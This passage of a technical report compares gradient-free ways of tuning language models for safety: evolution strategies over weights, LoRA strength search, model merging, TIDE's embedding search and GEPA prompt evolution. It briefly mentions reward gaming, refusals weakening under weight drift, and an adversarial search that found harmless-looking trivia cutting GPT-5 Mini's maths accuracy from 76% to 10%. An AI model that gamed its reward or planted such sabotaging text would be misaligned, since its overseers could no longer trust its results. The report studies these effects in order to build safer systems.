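| CMA-ES | Tens to about a thousand | Thousands, each fairly cheap | Needs larger populations |
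| ES | Thousands to billions | Thousands or more, run in parallel | Averages over candidates; needs a larger $\sigma$ |

A team setting five thresholds in a moderation system should use Bayesian optimisation if each setting takes an hour to test. If the same team were tuning a few hundred adapter parameters against a fast local classifier, CMA-ES would be the natural choice. Only ES is practical for all the weights of a model, but it needs a great many replies. Dailey and colleagues' experiments ran 500 rounds of 30 candidates on 800 problems, which takes 12 million replies. All four methods work by varying numbers, so a search over the wording of a prompt requires a different way of producing candidates.

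## Fine-tuning a model's weights without gradients

ES can search all the weights of a large language model, but storing 30 noisy copies of a seven-billion-parameter model would take about 420 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Qiu and colleagues avoid this as MeZO does, by storing only each candidate's random seed (the number that makes a random-number generator repeat the same sequence) and recreating the noise from it. Each round has five steps:

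1. Assign a seed to each of the 30 candidates.
2. For one candidate, generate the noise for the first layer of the model, scale it by $\sigma = 0.001$, and add it to that layer's weights. Do the same for every other layer.
3. Run the altered model on the training prompts with greedy decoding and record its reward.
4. Reset the generator to the same seed and subtract the same noise, which restores the original weights.
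5. When all 30 candidates have rewards, convert these to z-scores and apply the usual ES update, recreating the noise one layer and one seed at a time.

The procedure needs only enough memory for the model and one layer's noise. Separate machines can score the candidates at the same time, exchanging only seeds and rewards. Qiu and colleagues left out several refinements used in earlier versions of evolution strategies, including mirrored sampling and ranking, to show that the plain method was enough. Those earlier versions used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights.

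### Results on Countdown

The main test was the arithmetic game Countdown. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and its GRPO column shows the best of four variants.

| Model | Before tuning | PPO | Best GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
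| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings for all seven models, but for each reinforcement learning experiment they tried a small grid of learning rates and KL penalty weights and kept the best result. The baselines therefore got more tuning than ES, but this did not guarantee that they were strong. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, one implementation of GRPO solved less than 15% of the problems and another solved 27.8%.

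*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the same ES code with a GRPO implementation from a widely used library. On Llama-3.2-1B, ES solved 15.2% of the problems, close to the 16.8% in the table, but GRPO solved 37.6%. The two teams therefore disagree about how well GRPO can do on this model. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO scored 56.4% and ES scored 53.0%. GRPO was also slightly ahead in five of six comparisons on mathematics problems.

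Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared ES and GRPO on a newer four-billion-parameter Qwen model. ES solved 75.1% of Countdown problems after 100 rounds and 78.6% after 300, while GRPO solved 74.5%. They estimate that ES used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO in the shorter run and 11 times as much in the longer one. ES can match GRPO on this task, but its large leads in the table are probably partly due to weak baselines.

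Qiu and colleagues also report gains on other reasoning tests, namely mathematics, Sudoku (from 2.5% to 69.5%) and the ARC-AGI puzzles (from 0.2% to 29.5%). They ran no test of toxicity, refusals or broken safety rules. A Countdown reward resembles a violation count because a program marks each answer right or wrong. But an answer that passes the Countdown checker is correct, whereas a reply that passes a toxicity classifier may still be harmful.

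### What exists on safety

Very little published work tunes weights without gradients to improve a safety score, and no studies seem to do so for toxicity scores. Saglam and Kalogerias, for instance, alter the prompt's embeddings, not the weights.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) comes closest to this report's topic. Its method, ESPG, uses evolution strategies with a reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones helpfully, so the model cannot score well by refusing everything. Training uses a guardrail, but evaluation runs without it to match real use more closely. An automated judge checks both the model's visible reasoning and its answer for substantive help with the harmful request, because a model can give that help in its reasoning and then refuse. A missing answer does not count as a refusal, so producing nothing does not earn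 a good score either.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, use a zeroth-order method for the narrower purpose of making a model's refusals survive later changes, such as quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. They first give the model gradient-based safety training, then apply a few zeroth-order steps to the layers where noise or rounding does most damage to safety. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, according to HarmBench's own classifier.

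| Change to the model | Original | After gradient training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit quantisation of weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Strong random noise in the weights | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, gradient training, and the zeroth-order steps helped only after something had disturbed the model. Liu and colleagues found zeroth-order search too slow and unstable to replace gradient training. They also optimised an ordinary differentiable loss, so their results do not show how the method would perform on a classifier score or a violation count.

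Another approach learns from pairs of replies, one of which people preferred. DPO, a common gradient method for such data, widens the gap in probability between the two replies, but it can lower the probability of both. The lost probability then goes to other replies, including unsafe ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a small Gemma model that, before DPO, refused to help terrorists infiltrate a government agency but complied afterwards.

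ComPO adds random noise to the weights of the model's output layer and records only whether the preferred reply became more likely and the other less likely. It then combines many of these one-bit results into a direction for the weight update. The method is applied to preference pairs whose replies are too similar for DPO to handle well. It improved general preference scores on several model families, but its comparisons use the model's own probabilities, not a safety score.

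### Searching a few thousand numbers

*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) makes the search much smaller. It starts with LoRA, which leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary gradient training on example answers, first sets the thin matrices. A singular value decomposition then rewrites each thin matrix as a set of directions, each with a strength. ESSA freezes the directions and uses CMA-ES to search only the strengths.

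For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method searches over 1,792 numbers, with eight strengths per thin matrix, two thin matrices per weight matrix, four weight matrices per layer and 28 layers. It replaces the reinforcement learning stage but still needs gradients for the first stage.

| Method | Numbers tuned | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Checkable instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
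| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 72.3% | 45.1% |
| GRPO on LoRA weights | Tens of millions | 82.3% | 48.3% |
| PPO on LoRA weights | Tens of millions | 79.1% | 55.9% |
| ESSA | 2,000 to 4,000 | 86.7% | 55.5% |
| GRPO on all weights | 7 to 8 billion | 87.0% | 69.2% |

IFEval is the closest of these tests to a violation count, because a program checks whether each reply obeys instructions such as a length limit or a required keyword. ESSA scored well on it for such a small search, but GRPO, which trained all the weights, scored almost 14 percentage points higher. Some behaviour may need changes that ESSA cannot produce by adjusting existing strengths.

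In ESSA's one safety test, Korotyshova and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, with a small reward model as the scorer. ESSA reached a higher reward than GRPO on LoRA weights. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' replies to new prompts, it preferred each model 12% of the time and called the other 76% ties.

The gains seem to come from searching a small space with a population, rather than from CMA-ES in particular. In the same space, plain ES reached 89.3% on GSM8K, better than CMA-ES, and even random search reached 84.2%. Replacing the trained directions with random ones lowered the score by only 1.5 percentage points in a short run. When restricted to the same strengths, GRPO reached at most 51% on a harder mathematics test where ESSA reached 72%.

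### Merging models

Evolutionary model merging searches an even smaller space. It takes several models that developers tuned from the same base and looks for the best mixture of their weights. If $\theta_0$ is the base model and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ are the tuned ones, a simple mixture is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0),$$

and the search varies only the mixing weights $m_i$. Suppose a company has a strong coding model that complies with too many harmful requests, and a cautious assistant built from the same base. A search over two mixing weights could look for the most useful blend within a violation limit. With so few numbers, Bayesian optimisation would be a natural choice.

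Korotyshova and colleagues place GENOME and LoRAHub in this group, which they say combines existing models instead of learning new behaviour. If neither the coding model nor the assistant handles a certain kind of harmful request well, a blend probably won't either. Blending can also fail if the models partway between two good ones perform badly. Hoy and colleagues did not find this when they interpolated linearly between the weights of an ES-tuned model and a GRPO-tuned one. Accuracy at the intermediate points stayed close to, or above, a straight line between the accuracies of the two endpoints. This is encouraging for merging, although they measured accuracy on four tasks and not safety.

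### Forgetting and drift

Tuning all the weights can damage skills that the fitness function does not measure. Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday situations. With ES, the model nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 rounds, but its HellaSwag score kept falling after that, to about 10% below its best value. The HellaSwag score stayed stable under GRPO. The researchers used no other test of the model's earlier skills.

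The paper connects the loss to how far the weights moved. After 500 rounds, the ES model was about 1,000 times as far from the original as the GRPO model. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, whereas ES changed nearly all of them.

Hoy and colleagues measured a smaller but still very large gap, of 87 to 107 times, when they trained their Qwen model on four tasks in turn. They explain the drift as a random walk, in which the sideways part of each ES update builds up from round to round. On a completely flat fitness function with $d$ weights, the expected squared distance after $T$ rounds is

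$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.00075, 100 rounds, 4.02 billion weights and 30 candidates, chance alone would move the weights a distance of 86.8. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3, so chance would account for almost all of the movement. The small remainder was still enough to raise Countdown accuracy from about 20% to 75%.

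The formula also implies that a typical weight moved by 0.0014, slightly less than the 0.0015 of noise that each candidate received during the search. The tuned model was therefore about as far from the original as any candidate in the first round. After 300 rounds, it would be 1.7 times as far from the original.

The two teams' ratios differ partly because their runs had different lengths, and the distance grows with the square root of the number of rounds. But going from 100 rounds to 500 would multiply the distance by only 2.2, so differences in the models and GRPO settings presumably explain the rest of the gap.

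In Hoy and colleagues' runs, ES lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while GRPO ended at 78.3%. On IFEval, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Training for 300 rounds per task instead of 100 caused much more forgetting of the earlier tasks.

Drift does not always cause forgetting. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four tests outside its training data. Average accuracy rose from 42.9% to 44.0% with ES and to 45.6% with GRPO, and ES lowered no score by more than 0.7 points. The paper also traces the gains from ES to the small share of weights that changed most. If that holds more widely, a developer could undo the many small changes and keep most of the benefit.

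### Why KL divergence can stay low

Large weight drift can be consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding that ES changes a model's outputs less than GRPO does, because weights can move a long way in flat directions without changing the outputs much. When Qiu's team trained a model to give shorter answers, two ES settings ended with KL divergences of 0.27 and 0.81, against 1.4 to 1.6 for the GRPO settings that did not game the reward. KL divergence compares output probabilities, not weights, and it depends on which prompts the researcher uses. The table shows Hoy and colleagues' measurements after they trained two models on Countdown alone.

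| Prompts | Qwen, ES | Qwen, GRPO | Llama, ES | Llama, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (trained) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Mathematics | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chemistry | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

ES changed Qwen's outputs less than GRPO did on the trained task, but about three times as much as GRPO did on chemistry and reading. Measuring only the trained task would have suggested that ES changes the model less. Over the full sequence of four tasks, the change on other tasks averaged 53% of the change on the trained task for ES and 23% for GRPO, though the three repetitions differed widely. The Llama results, from a single run, do not show the same pattern after training on Countdown. Llama's Countdown accuracy still fell from 37% to 20% as ES trained it on the other tasks, while it stayed at 40% with GRPO.

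### What drift could do to safety training

No study described here measured refusals before and after tuning a model with ES on an unrelated task, so the effect of ES on existing safety training can only be inferred. Qiu and colleagues expect ES to preserve a model's ethical guardrails better than reinforcement learning does, because they saw less reward gaming with ES in the conciseness experiment. The findings on drift give a reason to expect the opposite, because ES moves the weights mostly at random and a reward for arithmetic does not measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

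Liu and colleagues show that random noise in the weights can weaken refusals. In their original model, the strongest noise raised compliance with harmful requests from 10.7% to 16.7% by HarmBench's classifier, and from 8.3% to 22.3% by Llama Guard's. The same noise more than doubled the model's perplexity, so it damaged much more than safety. Their noise may not be comparable in scale to the drift from ES, which also improves a model's scores on its training task. The experiment makes it plausible that this drift weakens refusals, but does not indicate by how much.

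The outcome probably depends on whether the fitness function includes refusals. If it does, ES favours weights whose noisy copies also refuse, which could make refusals more robust, as the zeroth-order steps did in Liu and colleagues' work. If it rewards only politeness, nothing prevents refusals of dangerous requests from drifting. A developer can reduce this risk by including harmful requests and ordinary tasks in the fitness function, stopping when the score levels off, and measuring KL divergence on prompts unrelated to the training. A larger population also reduces drift if the learning rate stays the same, but it requires more evaluations.

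### When this route is worth its cost

The clearest advantage of gradient-free fine-tuning is that it needs less memory. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gradient stage used 82 gigabytes at its peak, while the zeroth-order stage used 26. ESSA can also work with quantised weights, which gradient training handles less easily. Storing a 32-billion-parameter model's weights in four bits instead of 16 lowered ESSA's accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. With quantisation, one 80-gigabyte processor could test a candidate with 72 billion parameters, while GRPO had to split each copy of the model across four processors.

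The main burden is the number of replies the scorer has to judge. These counts cover complete training runs, not the replies needed to reach equal accuracy.

| Experiment | Gradient-free method | GRPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoy and colleagues, each task, 100 rounds | 600,000 | 40,320 | 15 |
| ESSA, checkable instructions | 1,764,000 | 122,880 | 14 |
| ESSA, school mathematics | 489,600 | 184,320 | 2.7 |
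| ESSA, school mathematics, smaller LoRA | 201,600 | 204,800 | 1.0 |

ES needs less computation per reply than GRPO because it skips backpropagation, so Hoy and colleagues estimated that it used only 3.7 times as much computation for 15 times as many replies. Scoring a reply, however, costs the same with either method. If a judge model charged a tenth of a cent per reply, scoring would cost $600 with ES and $40 with GRPO. The difference is unimportant with a rule checker or a small local classifier, but human raters would make ES unaffordable.

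Parallel hardware can offset the time needed to generate the extra replies. Using 128 processors, ESSA brought a 32-billion-parameter model to a set accuracy in mathematics 7.8 times as fast as GRPO on LoRA weights. Each ESSA step generated eight times as many replies in about the same time, because GRPO's fixed batch of 512 prompts left the processors underused. Korotyshova and colleagues did not try larger batches at that scale, so better settings for GRPO might narrow the gap.

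A team that can run backpropagation and pays for each score should normally choose a policy gradient. Searching the weights makes more sense when scoring is cheap and the team has many processors that can run the model but not train it. If the team already has a tuned adapter or several related models, ESSA or merging is a better first attempt than searching every weight, because both search far fewer numbers and limit how far most of the model's weights can change. All these methods require access to the weights, which customers of a hosted model do not have.

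## Searching over inputs and prompts while the weights stay fixed

A search can change a model's replies by changing its input while the weights stay fixed. TIDE (Saglam and Kalogerias) adjusts the embeddings of a single prompt until the reply is no longer toxic, then starts again for the next prompt. GEPA rewrites a system prompt once, and the new prompt then applies to every conversation.

### How TIDE changes one reply

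Each token's embedding in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers, so the search adjusts 14,080 numbers for an 11-token prompt. It aims to minimise the toxicity score of the text the model writes next.

1. **Perturb.** Make eight copies of the embeddings and add random noise with a scale of 0.1 to each.
2. **Generate.** Run the model on the current embeddings and the eight copies, which gives nine completions of 20 tokens each.
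3. **Score.** Send the completions to Perspective.
4. **Estimate a direction.** Compute the gradient estimate with a baseline described earlier, which weights each copy's noise by its change in score divided by the noise scale.
5. **Take a normalised step.** Divide the estimate $g$ by its own length and move the embeddings $X$ a fixed distance $\eta$ the opposite way: $X_{\text{new}} = X - \eta\, g / \lVert g \rVert$.
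6. **Stay close.** If the cosine similarity between the new embeddings and the original ones is below 0.2, pull the new ones back to that limit.
7. **Stop or repeat.** Generate from the new embeddings and stop if the score is below 0.5. Otherwise start again, for at most ten rounds.

Suppose the current completion scores 0.80, one noisy copy scores 0.30 and another scores 0.85. Their noise gets weights of −5 and +0.5. The step subtracts the estimate, so the embeddings move strongly towards the first copy and slightly away from the second. Normalising the step matters because the length of the raw estimate varies widely between prompts, and a single step size would otherwise be too large for some and too small for others.

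Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. A limit of 0.2 is loose because it allows angles of up to 78 degrees. When Saglam and Kalogerias tightened the limit, the completions became more fluent but also more toxic. Even with the loose limit, converting the adjusted embeddings back into tokens recovered the original prompt in every trial, so the model receives slightly different numbers for the same words.

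### Results on toxic prompts

The main test used 1,199 prompts from the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts. GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, completed each prompt three times. The share of prompts with at least one toxic completion fell from 0.639 to 0.003, or about four prompts. Perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53, so the text became somewhat less fluent.

The strongest competing method was RAD, which favours less toxic tokens as the language model generates text. It uses a separately trained reward model, and a setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly the reward model influences the choice of tokens. DeStein, another competing method, shifts the language model's internal activations.

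| Method | Share of prompts with a toxic completion | Highest score per prompt, averaged | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.639 | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| DeStein | 0.062 | 0.116 | 8.72 |
| RAD, $\beta$ = 50 | 0.120 | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| RAD, $\beta$ = 75 | 0.066 | 0.159 | 6.25 |
| RAD, $\beta$ = 500 | 0.005 | 0.062 | 35.79 |
| TIDE | 0.003 | 0.156 | 5.53 |

RAD came close to TIDE's share of toxic prompts only at a strength that ruined the text. TIDE's advantage is much smaller when measured by the average of the highest scores, where RAD with $\beta$ = 75 did almost as well. RAD's perplexity at that setting was 6.25, compared with 5.53 for TIDE.

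Saglam and Kalogerias ran the same test on three newer models. The table compares TIDE with the version of RAD whose perplexity was closest.

| Model | Toxic share, untreated | Toxic share, TIDE | Toxic share, RAD | Perplexity (untreated, TIDE, RAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.617 | 0.060 | 0.098 | 3.54, 5.21, 5.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.295 | 0.003 | 0.202 | 4.28, 4.20, 4.41 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.588 | 0.002 | 0.121 | 3.36, 4.57, 4.31 |

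TIDE worked least well on Llama, the largest of the four models, where about 70 prompts still produced a toxic completion. RAD's mean score on Llama was slightly lower than TIDE's, at 0.150 against 0.164. All four are base models, which continue a text and have had no safety training. The results are therefore weak evidence about chatbots, which produce fewer insults even without TIDE.

### Stopping on the score that judges the result

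TIDE stops once the Perspective score falls below 0.5, and the main result counts the prompts for which that score is above 0.5. The figure of 0.003 therefore largely reflects how often the search reached its stopping threshold. If Perspective wrongly rates an abusive completion as harmless, the search stops and the test counts the completion as a success. RAD, by contrast, had no access to the scores used to evaluate it.

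To check for this, Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the same completions with Detoxify. Each cell shows the average of the highest scores, first for TIDE and then for RAD at a similar perplexity.

| Model | Judged by Perspective | Judged by Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.184 / 0.194 | 0.123 / 0.127 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.144 / 0.275 | 0.091 / 0.237 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.151 / 0.206 | 0.112 / 0.145 |
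| GPT-2 Large | 0.156 / 0.209 | 0.114 / 0.121 |

TIDE is ahead under both Perspective and Detoxify, so its gains don't come only from exploiting Perspective's quirks. However, its lead on GPT-2 Large shrinks from 25% under Perspective to 6% under Detoxify, and on Llama the two methods are nearly level. The check covers average scores but not the share of toxic prompts, which the stopping rule affects most. Human raters would have been a better test than Detoxify, which is only partly independent because its training data came from Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective.

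The comparison also lacks a random-search baseline that scores the same number of completions. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE needed an average of 3.17 rounds per prompt, or about 29 scored completions. The baseline would generate 29 completions from randomly perturbed embeddings and keep the one with the lowest score. Without it, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the estimated direction and how much from trying repeatedly until a completion passes. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that detoxification needs only a roughly correct direction, which would explain why 8 or 16 copies are enough. Results did not improve steadily when they varied the number of copies from 1 to 128, which fits both explanations.

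### Temperature and delay

The main experiments used a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks the most probable token, so differences in score come mostly from the noise in the embeddings. At a temperature of 1.0, the choice of words and the scores are much more random. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore averaged eight completions for every evaluation, which raises the number of completions per round from nine to 72.

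With 25 completions per prompt at this temperature, the toxic share fell from 0.991 to 0.000 on GPT-2 Large and from 0.637 to 0.000 on Qwen3-4B. RAD's best results were 0.226 and 0.492. Perplexity nearly doubled on GPT-2 Large, from 7.66 to 13.98, but barely changed on Qwen3-4B. The zeros are surprising and would be worth replicating, because an average of eight scores can be below 0.5 even when some of them are above it.

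TIDE averaged 8.99 seconds per prompt on Llama, compared with one second for RAD. On the other models, it averaged between 2.9 and 4.5 seconds. The median on Llama was only 3.25 seconds, so a minority of difficult prompts took far longer than nine seconds. These times are for completions of 20 tokens. A chatbot's reply may be twenty times as long, every round of the search would have to generate several such replies, and the user could not see any text until the search had finished.

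TIDE also uses extra computation on harmless prompts, because it checks the score only after taking a step. On BOLD, a set of 23,679 prompts that rarely lead to toxic text, it ran one round for almost every prompt. Scoring the ordinary completion first, and starting the search only if that completion fails, would avoid most of this extra computation.

### One iteration of GEPA

*GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searches over written instructions. Changing random letters in a prompt mostly produces nonsense, so a second language model, the optimiser, creates candidates by revising the prompt. It first reads the replies, their scores and any written feedback from the scorer, such as which rule a reply broke. Each evaluation therefore provides much more information than the single number that evolution strategies use.

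Suppose the pool contains three system prompts for a chatbot, and each has a score from 0 to 1 on four validation conversations.

| Prompt | Angry customer | Request for a poison recipe | Question about mixing cleaning products | Python question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

GEPA first picks a prompt to revise. It keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one conversation, then removes any that another prompt matches or beats on every conversation. Prompt C ties for best on the Python question, but A scores at least as well on all four conversations, so C is removed. A has the best score on three conversations and B on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. A search that always revised the prompt with the best average would never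 revise B, the only prompt that handles the poison request well.

Suppose GEPA picks prompt B. It runs the chatbot with B on a small batch of training conversations, perhaps three, and the average score is 0.5. The feedback is that the chatbot refused to explain which cleaning products are dangerous together. The optimiser adds an instruction to answer questions whose purpose is to avoid an accident. GEPA then runs the revised prompt on the same three conversations. If the average rises, GEPA adds the revision to the pool and scores it on all the validation conversations. Otherwise, GEPA discards it. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

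### How well GEPA works

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO raised it to 48.9. GEPA used about 3,900 runs of the system per task, most of them for validation, and GRPO used 24,000. GRPO did better only on competition mathematics.

The task closest to safety was PUPA, in which a system must get help from another model without exposing the user's private information. The score rose from 80.8 to 91.9 with GEPA and to 86.7 with GRPO. The method of choosing which prompt to revise made a large difference. Always revising the best prompt gave 85.5 on PUPA, and keeping the four best gave 81.1, hardly better than the starting prompt.

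Later studies are less consistent.

- Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, found that reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA. But in two of their three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did.
- *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a gain from 85.2% to 90.8% on new mathematics problems, from a single optimisation run.
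- Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, gave GEPA only 30 training problems in arithmetic. Accuracy on 50 new problems fell from 62.4% with the starting prompt to 34.0% with the optimised one, averaged over five runs. A fixed prompt written by hand reached 70.0%.
- *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to make a model endorse users' actions only where a human respondent had. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had not found a single revision that beat the original prompt.

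Singh blames the drop on overfitting, since a few clustered failures among 30 examples can push the prompt towards a narrow strategy. A safety team with only a few dozen recorded violations would face the same risk, so it should compare the winning prompt with the starting prompt on new cases before using it.

### Evolving prompts for safety and usefulness together

GEPA keeps prompts that do well on different tasks, but it gives each task only one score. If that score measures usefulness, the search does not select for safety. One possible solution is to evolve a separate prompt for each aim and then combine them. *Harmony Harness* (2026) tested this on a harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic around a language-model agent. The paper reports how often the agent both completed a task and met the security requirements.

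| Harness | Tasks both completed and secure |
|---|---|
| Unevolved | 46.7% |
| Functional and safety prompts merged into one | 50.0% |
| Separately evolved functional and safety harnesses combined | 53.3% |
| Evolved for function only | 56.7% |

The combined harness did slightly worse than the one evolved for function alone. It completed 60% of tasks and was secure on 60%, but these were not all the same tasks. This mismatch was largest, at 20 points, when the harness was evolved for safety alone, because the agent was secure on tasks it failed to complete. However, the differences in the table are small. All four percentages are consistent with a test of 30 tasks, in which case the last two rows differ by one task.

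If a system is useful on 60% of tasks and safe on 60%, it could be both on anywhere from 20% to 60% of tasks. Separate averages for usefulness and safety cannot distinguish these cases, so the fitness function should also score each task on both aims at once.

*Harmony Harness* also evolved harnesses for both aims jointly, using a method that splits the problem into subproblems that each weight the aims differently. One run used six subproblems and 28 tasks and produced 24 new harnesses in four generations. After the first generation, one harness was best on both aims. From the second generation onwards, there were two leading harnesses, and neither beat the other on both aims.

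An older method, *Survival of the Safest* (2024), revises prompts for security until the gains become small, then for task performance, and keeps alternating. Evolving prompts for each aim in parallel and then crossing them gave unbalanced results, which agrees with the finding about combined harnesses.

Safety can also be a constraint on the search instead of one of its objectives. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a prompt search in commercial use that removes any prompt that violates a business rule, or gives it a fitness of zero, before selection. This controls what the prompt contains, but a model can still fail to follow a compliant prompt, so its replies need checking as well.

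*MOAE* runs its search separately for each user request. The agent first attempts the task under a default policy, a short set of written rules for planning, using tools and stopping. Then, in each of two generations, another model writes three new policies, aimed at task performance, the quality of the agent's steps, and safety. The search takes seven complete runs, including the first attempt.

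When *MOAE* picks a policy to make safer, it considers only those whose task score is close to the best so far. This prevents the search from starting with an agent that is safe because it does nothing. At the end, it discards any attempt that was less safe or less successful than the first, and uses the first if no others remain. On a travel-planning test, the method improved all three measures for all three models. In a separate test of budgets, seven runs achieved about 79% of the improvement in task score that 25 runs did.

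A search can also keep the prompt fixed and vary the replies. *LCO* (2026) samples several replies, uses a language model to combine and alter them, and then uses GPT-4o to choose the one that best balances effectiveness and safety. If every candidate violates the safety limits, the system halts instead of returning the least bad one.

### Choosing what to search

| | TIDE | GEPA | Weight tuning |
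|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Its input embeddings | Its system prompt | Its weights |
| When the scorer is needed | At every request | During the search | During the search |
| Extra cost per request | About 10 to 55 completions, each scored | A longer prompt | None |
| Can people read the change? | No | Usually | No |
| How to undo it | Nothing to undo | Edit or replace the text | Restore the old weights or remove the adapter |

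TIDE needs less access to a model than weight tuning does, but more than most customers have, because hosted services usually accept text and not embeddings. GEPA needs access only to the system prompt, and the prompts it evolves can transfer between models. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts evolved for the small Qwen model raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

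TIDE needs no training, but it has to generate and score replies for as long as it is in use. At 29 completions per prompt, about 20,000 difficult requests would require as many scored replies as one task in Hoy and colleagues' evolution strategies run. TIDE also depends on a scorer that responds quickly and stays available, and Perspective will soon go out of service.

Prompts optimised by GEPA can be long, and the model must process them on every call. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened the instructions from 358 to 1,599 tokens for a model that reviews another agent's tool calls. This improved performance by 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points on two measures, but added 1,241 tokens to every call to the reviewer. A longer prompt can still save time if it makes the replies shorter. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, the average response time fell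 from 65.9 to 45.8 seconds. Biddulph and Carroll shortened evolved prompts by having a language model propose passages to delete and testing each shorter version. They could often remove a substantial part without losing reward.

A person can usually read an evolved prompt's strategy in plain words, including any strategy for gaming the reward, and can delete one instruction while keeping the rest. TIDE's adjusted embeddings and tuned weights can't be read or edited this way. A developer can restore earlier weights, but this also removes the improvements from tuning.

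A person can read a prompt and still fail to predict its effect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective and searched for harmless-looking text that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The text they found included trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and it reduced accuracy from 76% to 10%. A reviewer would have found these sentences odd but would hardly have expected so large a drop.

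**How much each can change.** Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Align-Pro*, analyse a related setup in which one model rewrites a user's prompt $x$ as $x'$ before a frozen model answers it. If $\rho(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of each rewriting and $\pi_F(y \mid x')$ the frozen model's probability of reply $y$, the whole system gives that reply with probability

$$\tilde\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{x'} \pi_F(y \mid x')\,\rho(x' \mid x).$$

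Rewriting the input can only produce replies that the frozen model would already give to some other input. Its shortfall compared with fine-tuning is the reward that fine-tuning would add minus the reward that rewriting adds. Prompts should therefore work best for behaviour that a model is capable of but does not show by default, such as staying polite to a rude customer. They are less likely to help when the model cannot recognise a dangerous request under any instructions.

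For most teams that use a hosted model, prompt search is the only practical choice of the three and also the easiest to inspect. Its main weakness for safety is that each decision is based on few conversations. A revision that causes one extra violation per thousand replies will almost always pass GEPA's first small batch, and even 300 validation conversations have only a 26% chance of revealing it.

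## Deciding how many evaluations noisy and rare violations need

The number of cases needed to measure a low violation rate depends on the standard error, which is how far a measured rate typically falls from the true one. If a candidate breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent cases, then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

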